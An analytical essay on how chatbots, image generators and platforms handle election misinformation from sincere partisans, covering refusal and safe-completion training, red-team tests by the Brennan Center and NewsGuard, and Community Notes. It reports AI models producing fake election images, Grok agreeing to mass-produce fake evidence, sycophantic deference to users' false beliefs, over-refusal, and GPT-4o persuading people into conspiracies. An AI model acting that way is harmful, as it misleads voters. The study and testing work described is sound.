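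European regulators kept manipulation on their list of risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act published in July 2025. Developers of the most capable models who sign the code's safety chapter must assess four risks, including "harmful manipulation". The code describes this as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, by targeting large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised messages. The words "strategic" and "targeting" suggest that somebody has a plan, and the 500 voters don't have one.

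However, signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four the code names, and the Act defines such risks broadly enough to include foreseeable harm to society as a whole. A developer could therefore assess the combined effect of ordinary political requests under this provision, though nothing in the description of manipulation would prompt it to.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, comes closest to having a category for the problem. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the systemic risks include effects on jobs and human autonomy that build up across many users. But the report puts influence and manipulation under malicious use. It found that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human writing in experiments, and that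 real-world use of AI for manipulation was documented but not yet widespread. Someone looking for evidence of malicious use would not count the voters' posts.

Moving misleading political content into the systemic category would be easy, but deciding what should follow is harder. Any large movement changes what people believe, and its opponents will often call the change harmful. When a risk is structural, a company also has no one to warn or ban, so its measures have to affect everybody a little, as Facebook's cap on invitations did, and innocent users will notice them.

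A developer could at least measure the problem in aggregate. Anthropic's study of 250,000 conversations shows that a company can examine chatbot use this way. The same method could reveal that hundreds of users in one county had asked about the same touchscreen within a few hours, which no single conversation would show. It would not reveal whether the machine was at fault, because a surge of complaints looks the same whether or not the complaints are correct. The company would still have to find out what had happened in the polling place before deciding what to tell the next person who asked.

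## Whether refusal training can work when the user is sincere

When the next person asks about the touchscreen, the model has to answer within seconds. It has her request and the rest of the conversation, and sometimes a picture she uploaded or a profile saved from earlier chats. It seldom has evidence of her motive. It has no information about how many followers she has, whether she will post the result or delete it, or whether 500 other people in her county have just asked for much the same thing.

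OpenAI used to train ChatGPT models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user's wording suggested about their intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) call this approach brittle in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. In one of their examples, o3 refused a request that sounded malicious but fully answered one that sounded technical, although both asked for the same information. A sincere partisan has no malicious intent for such a model to detect. If it asked the voter why she wanted her post, she would truthfully say that people should know what had happened to her ballot.

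But a model can also refuse because of what a request would produce. For example, it can decline to write a leaflet telling Americans to vote by text message, whatever the user believes, because the instructions are wrong. So sincerity alone doesn't defeat refusal training. It becomes a problem when the model cannot tell from the request that the content would mislead, because the only remaining clue would be bad intent, which a sincere user doesn't have.

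### Six hundred election prompts

In April 2026 Anthropic reported results for two of its models on 600 prompts based on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half were harmful, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. The models were supposed to decline the harmful requests and comply with the legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 did so every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 per cent of the time, making one mistake.

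A second test simulated influence operations in multi-turn conversations, using tactics a bad actor might use. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.7 did so 94 per cent of the time. The lower scores are unsurprising, because the purpose of a long conversation may only become clear gradually.

Requests from sincere partisans fit neither test well. A tester has to know that the result would mislead before putting a prompt in the harmful half, and on the morning of the election nobody knows whether the touchscreen story would mislead. The best response to the voter is somewhere between complying and declining. A model could help her describe what she saw, tell her that a badly calibrated screen can cause it, and advise her not to state as fact that somebody rigged the machine. A test that rewards compliance on half its prompts and refusal on the other half is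 not designed to measure that kind of response. The simulated operations are even further from her case, since they involve fake personas and deceptive amplification, while she posts under her own name.

Opus 4.7's perfect score suggests that most of the 600 prompts were clear cases. By a common statistical rule of thumb, a model that makes no mistakes on 300 legitimate prompts could still wrongly refuse up to about 1 per cent of similar requests. That rate would be a minor nuisance for any one user, but would mean many wrongful refusals across millions of users.

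### What outside testers found

Other researchers tested the chatbots before the midterms. In October, Toluse Olorunnipa of *The Atlantic* called the results "ominous" in an article quoted in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026). Several chatbots produced realistic pictures of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox, a man trying to vote with a foreign passport, and FBI agents investigating a voter-registration group. They also produced fraudulent government documents and fake videos of officials.

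These examples closely resemble the ones in a study by the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school. Abdiaziz Ahmed, who worked on the study, summarised it in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026). The image results were bad, but the text results were much better. The testers took false claims from the profiles and posts of election deniers and put them to six chatbots. All six declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure.

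This study is the closest to a test with sincere partisans, because the testers posed as people who sympathised with the conspiracy theories. Lawrence Norden, one of the study's authors, told Hendrix he had feared the chatbots would agree with the testers. Instead, the chatbots often praised the testers' patriotism, sympathised with their suspicions and then gave them the facts. Norden thinks this works better on suspicious people than telling them they are idiots.

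Chatbots also did "surprisingly well" against foreign propaganda, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). In an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, testers asked 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had pushed since December 2025. The summaries that some search engines put above their results were less dependable than the chatbots.

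But the answers were often wrong in their details. In the Brennan Center's study, half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Claude, for example, rightly rejected the idea that one bribed worker could rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. The company Forum AI asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

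The chatbots could also draw on years of published debunking. Norden expects new rumours to repeat the old themes, so this material should still help. But earlier writing about rigged voting machines doesn't show what happened on one touchscreen this morning, and a model might dismiss a real fault because the complaint sounds like an old conspiracy theory.

Sincere partisans also ask for different things. The testers wanted to know whether a chatbot would endorse a claim, whereas the voter wants help with her post, which a model can edit without endorsing. Sometimes a request only implies the false belief, as when someone asks why the county ignored its rigged machines. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) examines whether three models notice and reject such assumptions in political questions. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) assesses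 how six models handle users' unverified claims. Such tests are closer to what a sincere partisan would type than a set of plainly harmful requests is.

Refusals are weakest for images. Every tool the Brennan Center tested produced convincing fakes. Most chatbots refused when the testers asked for help making fake evidence in bulk, but Grok agreed, saying, "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities."

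The center repeated its tests on six image generators in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real safety improvements at only one company, OpenAI. Meta AI made a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures, although it kept an invisible one, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). Some tools partly complied. The video and image generator Runway, when asked for a scene of someone tampering with postal ballots, drew the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. Ahmed thinks an outright refusal would sometimes be better, since such a picture already contains most of the fake.

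The testers knew they were asking for fakes, and the tests did not measure how many voters see such pictures. But the failures also matter when the user is sincere, because an image generator will make the same picture for someone who believes she is illustrating a real event.

### A million partisan requests

Some invented numbers show what a filter for malicious users would do to a crowd of mostly sincere ones. Suppose that a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests for partisan content, of which 1,000 come from covert operators and the rest from sincere partisans. A filter catches 90 per cent of the operators' requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

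- Operators: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900 requests flagged
- Sincere partisans: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990 requests flagged

That makes 10,890 flagged requests, of which only about 8 per cent come from operators. The rest come from people who meant no harm. The filter rarely flags a sincere request, but it examines so many of them that its mistakes far outnumber the operators' requests it stops.

Suppose that 5 per cent of the sincere requests yield misleading content, or 49,950 items. A perfect filter for malice would stop all 1,000 of the operators' requests but let all 49,950 items through, because the users who asked for them were not malicious.

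The share of flagged requests that come from operators depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Requests flagged | Share from operators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,890 | 8 per cent |
| The filter wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of sincere requests, not 1 per cent | 1,899 | 47 per cent |
| Operators send 10,000 of the million requests, not 1,000 | 18,900 | 48 per cent |

The 5 per cent is also a guess. If only 0.1 per cent of sincere requests produced misleading content, there would be 999 such items, about as many as the operators' requests.

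Counting requests also makes the operators look smaller than they are. The Kenyan marketer whom Anthropic caught asked for tweets in batches of 50. If every operator did the same, 1,000 requests would produce 50,000 items, almost exactly as many as the sincere partisans produce. If each operator's request yielded only one item, that item would need about 50 times as many readers as the average sincere one for the two groups to have equal reach. The Central African radio station could easily reach that many people, but the French agency's articles went unread.

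So the calculation cannot show which group misleads more people. But whatever numbers are used, a better detector of malice will not reduce content from people who have none.

### The cost of refusing too much

To stop the 49,950 misleading items, a developer would have to filter the content itself. Suppose its filter classifies content correctly 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the content is misleading. It would stop about 47,450 of the misleading items. It would also block about 47,450 of the 949,050 sincere requests that would have produced nothing misleading, so half of the people it refused would have done nothing wrong. A real filter may be less accurate than that, given how many errors Forum AI found in the chatbots' own answers about elections.

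Researchers call the rejection of legitimate requests over-refusal. In politics, it does more than inconvenience users. A voter whose machine is faulty gets no help reporting it, and one who is mistaken learns nothing from a refusal and may even take it as proof that somebody is hiding the truth. The Arizona woman deleted her posts about Sharpies because she had read an explanation, which a model that only declined to help would not have given her.

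Refusals may also affect one party's supporters more than the other's. Nearly all the most influential repeat spreaders of false stories in 2020 supported Trump. A model that declined every request for a familiar story of election fraud would therefore refuse his supporters more often than their opponents, even if its developer applied the same rule to everyone. Those supporters would have some reason to suspect bias, and the developer would find it hard to convince them otherwise.

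A better refusal would help. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that steers a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests count as acceptable. The voter could then at least find out how to report the machine and how to check her choice on the printed ballot.

### The cost of agreeing too much

A model can also make the opposite mistake and go along with whatever the user believes, which researchers call sycophancy. This may harm a sincere partisan more than a refusal would, because she comes away with a better-written case for her mistaken belief and what looks like a second opinion in its favour.

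How often models defer to a user's mistaken view depends on the task. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" should be a separate diagnosis, cites SycEval, a benchmark of questions about mathematics and medicine. Models abandoned a correct answer to match a user's false belief in 14.66 per cent of cases. On another benchmark, which used medical images and biased suggestions from users, even the best commercial model had a sycophancy rate of about 46 per cent.

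The same paper proposes that users and chatbots can strengthen each other's beliefs. A social media feed mostly influences the user, but in a conversation the user also shapes what the model writes next. The voter might say that the machine behaved oddly, and the model might rephrase this more formally as "irregularities". She might then ask who was behind the irregularities, and by the end neither of them would be treating a faulty screen as a possible explanation.

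Political questions seldom have a correct answer, so Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured how far models' responses shifted when prompts included information about the user. They wrote 450 dilemmas about American policy, each with a neutral news item, and asked 13 models to comment. Some prompts said nothing about the user. Others described the user's political type, gave the user's opinion in the first person, or did both. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13, scored each response from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right), and the researchers compared these scores with those for prompts that said nothing about the user.

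Models that were easily swayed by a user's stated opinion were not necessarily swayed by a user's stated identity, or the reverse. When a prompt contained both, the combined effect was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. The researchers also gave some models a political persona to see whether it would make them harder to sway. The persona changed the models' starting positions but had little effect on how far users moved them.

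This sensitivity to labels matters to companies that encourage people to save a personal profile. If the voter's profile says she is a conservative, a chatbot could slant its reply before she has said what she thinks of the machine. But a shift on a policy question is not a factual error, and the researchers tested mainly older or smaller models, with reasoning set as low as possible. The leading models of late 2026 may behave differently.

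The chatbots the Brennan Center tested did not give in when the testers pressed them. Stolen-election stories are so well known that a model has plenty of evidence against them, and developers have had years to prepare. A model would have much less evidence against a new rumour about one county's voting machines. Norden said his encouraging result might not last.

A model can make a post more convincing without expressing agreement, for example by fixing the grammar, deleting "I think" and adding a confident headline. That model would still get a perfect score on a test that checks only for agreement.

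### Judging the answer instead of the user

OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025 as an alternative to choosing between refusing and complying. This training judges the model's answer rather than the user's intent. In the first stage, the model learns from examples to choose between answering directly, giving general help that stays within the safety policy, and declining with a reason and some alternatives.

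The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training process adjusts it towards those with higher scores. One grader gives each answer a safety score, *s*, and another a helpfulness score, *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward, *r*, is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Since the reward is the product of the two scores, an answer has to do well on both. Suppose the voter asks for a post saying that somebody rigged the machine, and the safety policy forbids unsupported accusations of fraud. A post that makes the accusation might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. The helpfulness score also counts how well an answer serves the user's underlying goals, so a post that describes what she saw and asks the county to investigate might score 0.7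 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.7. Over many such examples, the model would learn to write the third kind of answer.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT users. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The one with safe completions was safer on ambiguous requests, about as safe on malicious ones, and more helpful. GPT-5 was also safer than o3, which had learned to refuse, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy found GPT-5 more helpful in 56 per cent of comparisons and o3 in 32 per cent.

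The prompts covered subjects such as crime, erotic content, hate speech and private data, and the paper does not list political claims among them. The method would need some changes to work on political claims. In biology, more detailed answers are usually more dangerous, so a general answer is safer. But making a misleading political claim vaguer does not make it safer, and a more specific answer is often safer for the voter because it is easier to check. For example, a report that one machine in one polling place highlighted the wrong name at 8:15 is easier to check than "The machines were rigged."

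Safe-completion training also needs a policy defining which political claims are unsafe, and a grader who knows enough to apply it. The developer still has to judge what the voter says about the machine, but doesn't have to judge her motives unless she states a clear intention to do harm, in which case the model should still refuse. And because the grader scores one answer at a time, the training would miss the harm that adds up across hundreds of accurate paragraphs about touchscreens.

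### Cartoons instead of photographs

For some pictures, a developer can also avoid judging the claim. Since October 2026, ChatGPT has drawn scenes of election interference as cartoons. OpenAI does the same with scenes that may discourage people from voting, and says this "preserves room for illustrations and social commentary". Its rules against election interference still apply to the cartoons.

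In its first round of tests, the Brennan Center sometimes got realistic fakes from ChatGPT, but in October it consistently got cartoons. When the testers asked for a fake memo from the Department of Homeland Security, one version of ChatGPT drew a cartoon of a memo and another refused.

This suits sincere users unusually well because nobody tells the voter that she is wrong. If somebody did rig the machine, she loses very little by being refused, since an invented photograph would not have been evidence of the rigging.

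But the safeguard covers a narrow set of subjects. Eight days after OpenAI announced it, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that the company's new image generator had produced images relaying false claims about midterm candidates in 80 per cent of cases. A picture can embarrass a candidate without showing interference or discouraging anyone from voting, so it can fall outside OpenAI's description. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) notes that AI video tools had once kept public figures off-limits, but that platforms were already making it normal to depict them.

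The rule also would not have covered the invented face of the immigration agent in Minneapolis, because it had nothing to do with an election. A cartoon keeps people from mistaking the illustration for proof, but it can't stop them from believing the accusation it illustrates.

### What OpenAI's Model Spec asks for

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Under its principle "Seeking the Truth Together", ChatGPT should be objective by default while leaving the user in control. It should not manipulate the user or conceal relevant facts to push them towards a view. It should therefore tell the voter that a badly calibrated screen can highlight the wrong name, but it should not quietly rewrite her post to say what it thinks she ought to believe.

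On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) makes faithfulness the foundation. Within limits that OpenAI sets, models should serve what people value, and ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest signal of what that is. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

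The voter asks the model to make her post stronger, presumably because she wants people to learn the truth about the machine. A model faithful to that aim would tell her about calibration before editing her post, and honesty would require the same. In this respect a sincere user is easier to help than a propagandist, whose aims would conflict with honesty because he already knows that the story is false and has no use for a correction.

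But some partisans care more about beating the other side than about being accurate, even when they believe what they post. A model cannot distinguish the two kinds of partisan from one request. If it treats the instruction as the clearest signal, it will probably mention the screen and then strengthen the post anyway.

The document also prevents nothing unless OpenAI trains its models to follow it, and research on sycophancy shows how easily a model can drift towards pleasing the user instead. Judgement is harder to predict than a fixed rule, too. Anyone who asks ChatGPT for a picture of ballot-stuffing can expect a cartoon, but two voters with the same story about the same machine may get different amounts of help with their posts, and neither can know in advance how much.

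## What could work without judging intent

Stylised images and safe completions limit what a chatbot produces. Other measures apply after a picture or post leaves the chatbot, and they treat sincere voters and paid operators alike. They mark where a picture came from, attach a correction, slow sharing, or restrict accounts that repeatedly spread rumours. Most depend on social media companies rather than AI developers.

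### Marks of origin

Provenance marking records which tool made a file. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes two kinds. Content Credentials are metadata that record where an image came from and how it was edited. They follow C2PA, a standard maintained by an industry coalition, and carry a cryptographic signature that lets other software check who issued the record. A screenshot or a change of file format can remove them. SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, changes the image's pixels in a pattern that people can't see but a detector can. It holds less information than the metadata but is more likely to survive a screenshot.

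OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to images in 2024. In May 2026 it added the SynthID watermark and previewed a tool that lets anyone check an image for either mark. It extended the watermark and the tool to audio in July, and in October began extending its provenance work to text in the European Union to comply with the AI Act.

A positive result from the tool is good evidence that OpenAI's software made the image, but a negative result proves very little. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance*, the file may have lost its marks, or another company's model may have made the image. The tool could not have shown people in Minneapolis that Grok had invented the immigration agent's face.

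Most people will never use such a tool, so the marks matter mainly if platforms read them and label the content. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested this in 2025 by posting AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second test, with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

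Results also varied with the tool that made the content. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. Meta did not seem to attach Content Credentials to images from its own AI site, although it sits on the coalition's steering committee.

### What a mark of AI origin leaves open

Even if platforms labelled every AI image, readers would not know which posts to believe. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, point out that a watermark shows which model produced something but not whether it is true. An AI-made diagram can correctly explain how a ballot scanner works, and a real photograph can have a false caption. AI labels would not have applied to SharpieGate, because the pens, the ink and the video were real. If the voter with the touchscreen story asks a chatbot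 to correct her spelling, a watermark on the text would show only that she had help from AI.

A label is more useful when people treat a picture as evidence. Someone who knows that the agent's face is AI-generated has no reason to go looking for the man. But people also draw conclusions from the absence of a label. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people to judge news posts that combined true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, but they also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI images. A real photograph of ink bleeding through a ballot could therefore become more convincing on a platform that labels AI images.

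A warning does not cancel the effect of a fake either. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a deepfake in which a fictional official admits to taking a bribe. They asked viewers whether he was guilty, on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). In one experiment, viewers who received no warning gave an average answer of 2.14. Viewers who first read that the video was a deepfake averaged 0.62, and a control group, who saw a version with the confession hidden by background noise, averaged −0.29. The warning removed a little over 60 per cent of the video's influence. Each group had fewer than 50 people, and the researchers could not rule out that some viewers treated the video as part of the fictional story they had to judge.

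Labels that warn of harm may discourage sharing more than labels that identify content as AI-generated. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a comparison by Wittenberg and colleagues in which both kinds of label reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that only identified posts as AI-generated had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. A British survey experiment, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), also found that AI labels had limited effects beyond lowering perceived accuracy. However, someone has to decide that content is misleading before adding a warning of harm.

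### Corrections written by other users

Through Community Notes, volunteers on X write notes about misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note publicly once people who usually disagree have found it helpful. None of this requires judging why someone posted. Meta has adopted X's algorithm for use on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the core of the algorithm. It predicts the rating that a user *u* will give a note *n*:

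predicted rating = *μ* + *i*(*u*) + *i*(*n*) + *f*(*u*) × *f*(*n*)

Here *μ* is a baseline for all ratings, *i*(*u*) is how generously the user usually rates notes, and *i*(*n*) is how helpful the note is. The two *f* terms place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from past ratings. If a conservative praises a note that conservatives tend to like, the product of the *f* terms accounts for much of the praise, and the note gets little credit for it. Shared viewpoint cannot explain praise from both sides, so that praise raises *i*(*n*). To appear publicly, a note needs an *i*(*n*) of at least 0.40 and an *f*(*n*) between −0.5 and 0.5, and must meet other conditions.

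The algorithm also keeps *i*(*n*) low until enough people have rated the note. Suppose *k* people have rated it, and *a* is the average part of their ratings that the other terms do not explain. Then:

*i*(*n*) = *a* × *k* / (*k* + 8.97)

A note with an average of 0.8 reaches 0.40 after 9 ratings, but one with an average of 0.5 needs 36. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had met every other condition and were waiting for more ratings. About a third would eventually pass if they kept getting similar ratings, but 44 per cent of the older notes in that third received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

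X publishes about 9 per cent of all Community Notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and Meta reports publishing 6 per cent. Professional fact-checkers are not faster. In the 2022 US midterms, half of their checks came out four days or more after the story first appeared.

Community notes lose most of their potential effect because they appear late. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts from 2023, comparing those that received a public note with similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. Once a note was attached, a post gained 46.1 per cent fewer reposts than expected, but over its whole life the reduction was only 11.6 per cent. Dividing the second figure by the first shows that about a quarter of the expected reposts were still to come when the note appeared.

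A note with the average delay would have come too late for SharpieGate. The post accusing Arizona Democrats went up late on election night, so the note would have appeared in the early hours of 5 November, more than half a day after the burst of 80,000 tweets.

AI could shorten the wait. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose notes, while people still do the rating. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes shown publicly each day has since grown by 86 per cent. In June 2026, one AI writer produced 52 per cent of those notes. But faster writing does not give the volunteers more time to rate. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger than those behind earlier published notes, but this would bring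 notes forward by a median of only 0.9 hours.

Notes are also least likely to appear on the subjects partisans care about most. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites research that found accurate notes were less likely to earn "helpful" status on polarising subjects such as national elections. A note explaining the touchscreen fault would need approval from some people inclined to think the machine was rigged.

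*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes two analyses by the same researchers. The first found that displaying notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61 per cent, while the later one found no effect on engagement with misinformation. These findings could both be right if notes reduce the spread of the posts that receive them, but most misleading posts receive no note or receive one too late.

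Notes do seem to affect some authors. Miller and colleagues cite a finding that a note roughly doubles the odds that the author deletes the post. Some may just be embarrassed, but others may have learned that they were wrong, like the Arizona woman who deleted her posts about Sharpies.

### Slowing people down

Friction makes sharing slightly slower or harder for everyone. Accuracy prompts are a mild form of friction. Some ask people to rate an unrelated headline before they decide what to share, as *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes. In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation* (2022), Pennycook and Rand pooled 20 of their own experiments, with almost 27,000 participants, and found that the prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by about 10 per cent relative to a control group.

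A voter who has thought about her touchscreen all morning will probably pass the prompt and post anyway. Before writing the post, a chatbot could usefully ask her a more specific question, such as which part she witnessed herself.

Limits on sharing do not depend on what people believe. Shortly before the 2020 election, Twitter began prompting people who pressed the retweet button to add a comment, though they could still retweet without one. Twitter reported that retweets and quotes combined fell by 20 per cent. It dropped the change that December. SharpieGate spread while the prompt was in place, which suggests that friction this mild cannot stop a story that prominent people want to promote. Facebook's limits on group invitations had a similar weakness. Twitter's prompt also appeared whatever the tweet contained, so it slowed fact-checks too.

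Prebunking, which teaches people to recognise a manipulative technique before they meet it, has small effects too. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) draws on a large YouTube experiment with short videos about such techniques. The most effective video had an effect size (Cohen's *h*) of 0.13, roughly the difference between 50 and 56.5 per cent of viewers giving the right answer. To apply this result to Twitter, the researchers had to assume that the benefit carried over from YouTube, lasted a month and led people to share less misinformation.

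### Answers from officials and chatbots

The county that runs the voter's polling place can find out what was wrong with the screen sooner than any fact-checker. If it posts an explanation within an hour, local news sites and chatbots can pass it on while people are still deciding what to think. OpenAI has built a related service into ChatGPT, which gives users voting rules, deadlines and polling places with links to official sources. The civic organisation Democracy Works compiles this information with state and local officials and monitors it for changes.

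That covers rules officials know in advance, but not a fault that appeared this morning. Counties would need a way to report faults as they happen, and their first explanation could be wrong. The voter also suspects the county itself, so its denial may reassure her undecided neighbours without persuading her. A repair log, or an invitation to watch staff test the machine, would probably help more than a statement.

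Chatbots can also argue with people who already hold a false belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people described a conspiracy theory they believed and why, and GPT-4 Turbo answered their reasons with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found a similar result when participants thought they were talking to a person, which suggests that the arguments matter more than any special trust in machines.

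But a chatbot can use the same method to strengthen a false belief. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against theories that participants were unsure about. A version without safeguards was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it, and the standard version produced similar results. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it far less persuasive when it argued for the theories, and a corrective conversation afterwards reversed the new beliefs.

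These dialogues suit sincere partisans better than any other measure here, because they depend on a person being able to change her mind. They work best on old theories, for which the model has plenty of evidence, and less well on rumours that are a few hours old.

People also have to start the conversation, though many already do. Miller and colleagues explain that X treats posts such as "@grok is this true?" as a sign that users want a note. The people who ask may be less sure of a story than the people spreading it.

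### Accounts that spread one rumour after another

Starbird, DiResta and DeButts suggest concentrating on repeat amplifiers, which largely turns the problem back into one of identifiable actors. A platform can count how many misleading stories an account has spread without deciding whether its owner believed them. A rule for people with large audiences is also easier to defend than one for everybody. It is reasonable to expect someone with 245,000 followers to call the county before posting photographs of discarded ballots, and less reasonable to expect it of a voter with 20.

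A platform still needs someone to decide which stories are misleading. Meta used to pay fact-checkers to do this in the United States, but in January 2025 it announced that it would replace them with Community Notes. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2026) says the company still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes. Many rumours about pens and touchscreens could stay up under that standard.

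People face little penalty when their posts receive notes. According to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), neither Meta nor X automatically reduces the reach of a post with a note, and some evidence suggests that the attention brings its author more followers. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) reports that followers stay loyal to accounts whose posts are fact-checked this way. In the field experiment in *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025), nudging people who followed misinformation accounts did not change whom they followed.

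A platform could penalise accounts whose posts repeatedly receive public notes. For example, it could stop recommending an account for a month after three of its posts had received notes within 90 days. X publishes its notes and ratings, so outsiders could check whether it applied the rule fairly. But notes are scarce on divisive subjects, and a penalty would give partisans a stronger motive to vote notes down.

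The largest amplifiers may also have the most power over enforcement. Elon Musk, who shared the Harris parody without its label, owns X, and Donald Trump has his own network. American courts would probably strike down a law ordering platforms to restrict such people's political speech. Journalists and researchers can publish lists of repeat spreaders but cannot limit anyone's reach.

AI developers can do little of what platforms do, because they do not control who sees an influencer's posts. OpenAI has offered to work with social media companies that want to use provenance marks when they decide which civic content to recommend. That could reduce the reach of fabricated photographs, but not of genuine photographs with false captions.

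### Which measures would also slow a campaign

| Measure | Against sincere partisans | Against an organised campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance marks | Useful for invented pictures, because people who trust a picture rarely try to remove its marks | Weak, because operators can remove marks or use models that add none |
| Community Notes | Effective on posts that get one in time | The same, but operators can also manipulate the ratings |
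| Friction | A small reduction in sharing | Slows real users who share the campaign's posts, more than its own accounts |
| Local corrections and AI dialogues | Can change the author's mind | Can change the audience's mind, but not the operator's |
| Limits on repeat amplifiers | Cut off the route to a large audience | Cut off the same route, unless the campaign builds or buys new accounts |

Provenance marking helps defenders most clearly when the user is sincere. Germani and Spitale cite attacks that erase up to 99 per cent of a watermark's signal, and others that forge a mark on genuine work. A campaign could erase the mark on a fake to pass it off as a photograph, or forge one on a real photograph to discredit it. The people who asked Grok to unmask the agent wanted to know who he was, so they had no reason to do either.

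Community Notes are more exposed to campaigns. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings. With honest raters and a realistic number of ratings, the algorithm left at least 40 per cent of helpful notes unpublished. When about 12 per cent of raters consistently marked down notes they knew to be helpful, it published no helpful notes. These are simulations of the core algorithm, and X has other defences. But the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* recommended in March 2026 that Meta initially leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks because of the danger of manipulation.

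Sincere partisans can do similar damage without a plan. Someone who thinks a correction is propaganda will rate it unhelpful, and the algorithm receives the same rating an operator would have given.

Friction and limits on amplifiers apply most evenly to both groups, because campaigns also depend on real people to spread their posts. Rally Forge, for example, reached most of its Facebook audience in 2020 through reshares by unconnected users. A platform that slowed those reshares would have reduced the firm's audience without having to identify who ran the accounts.
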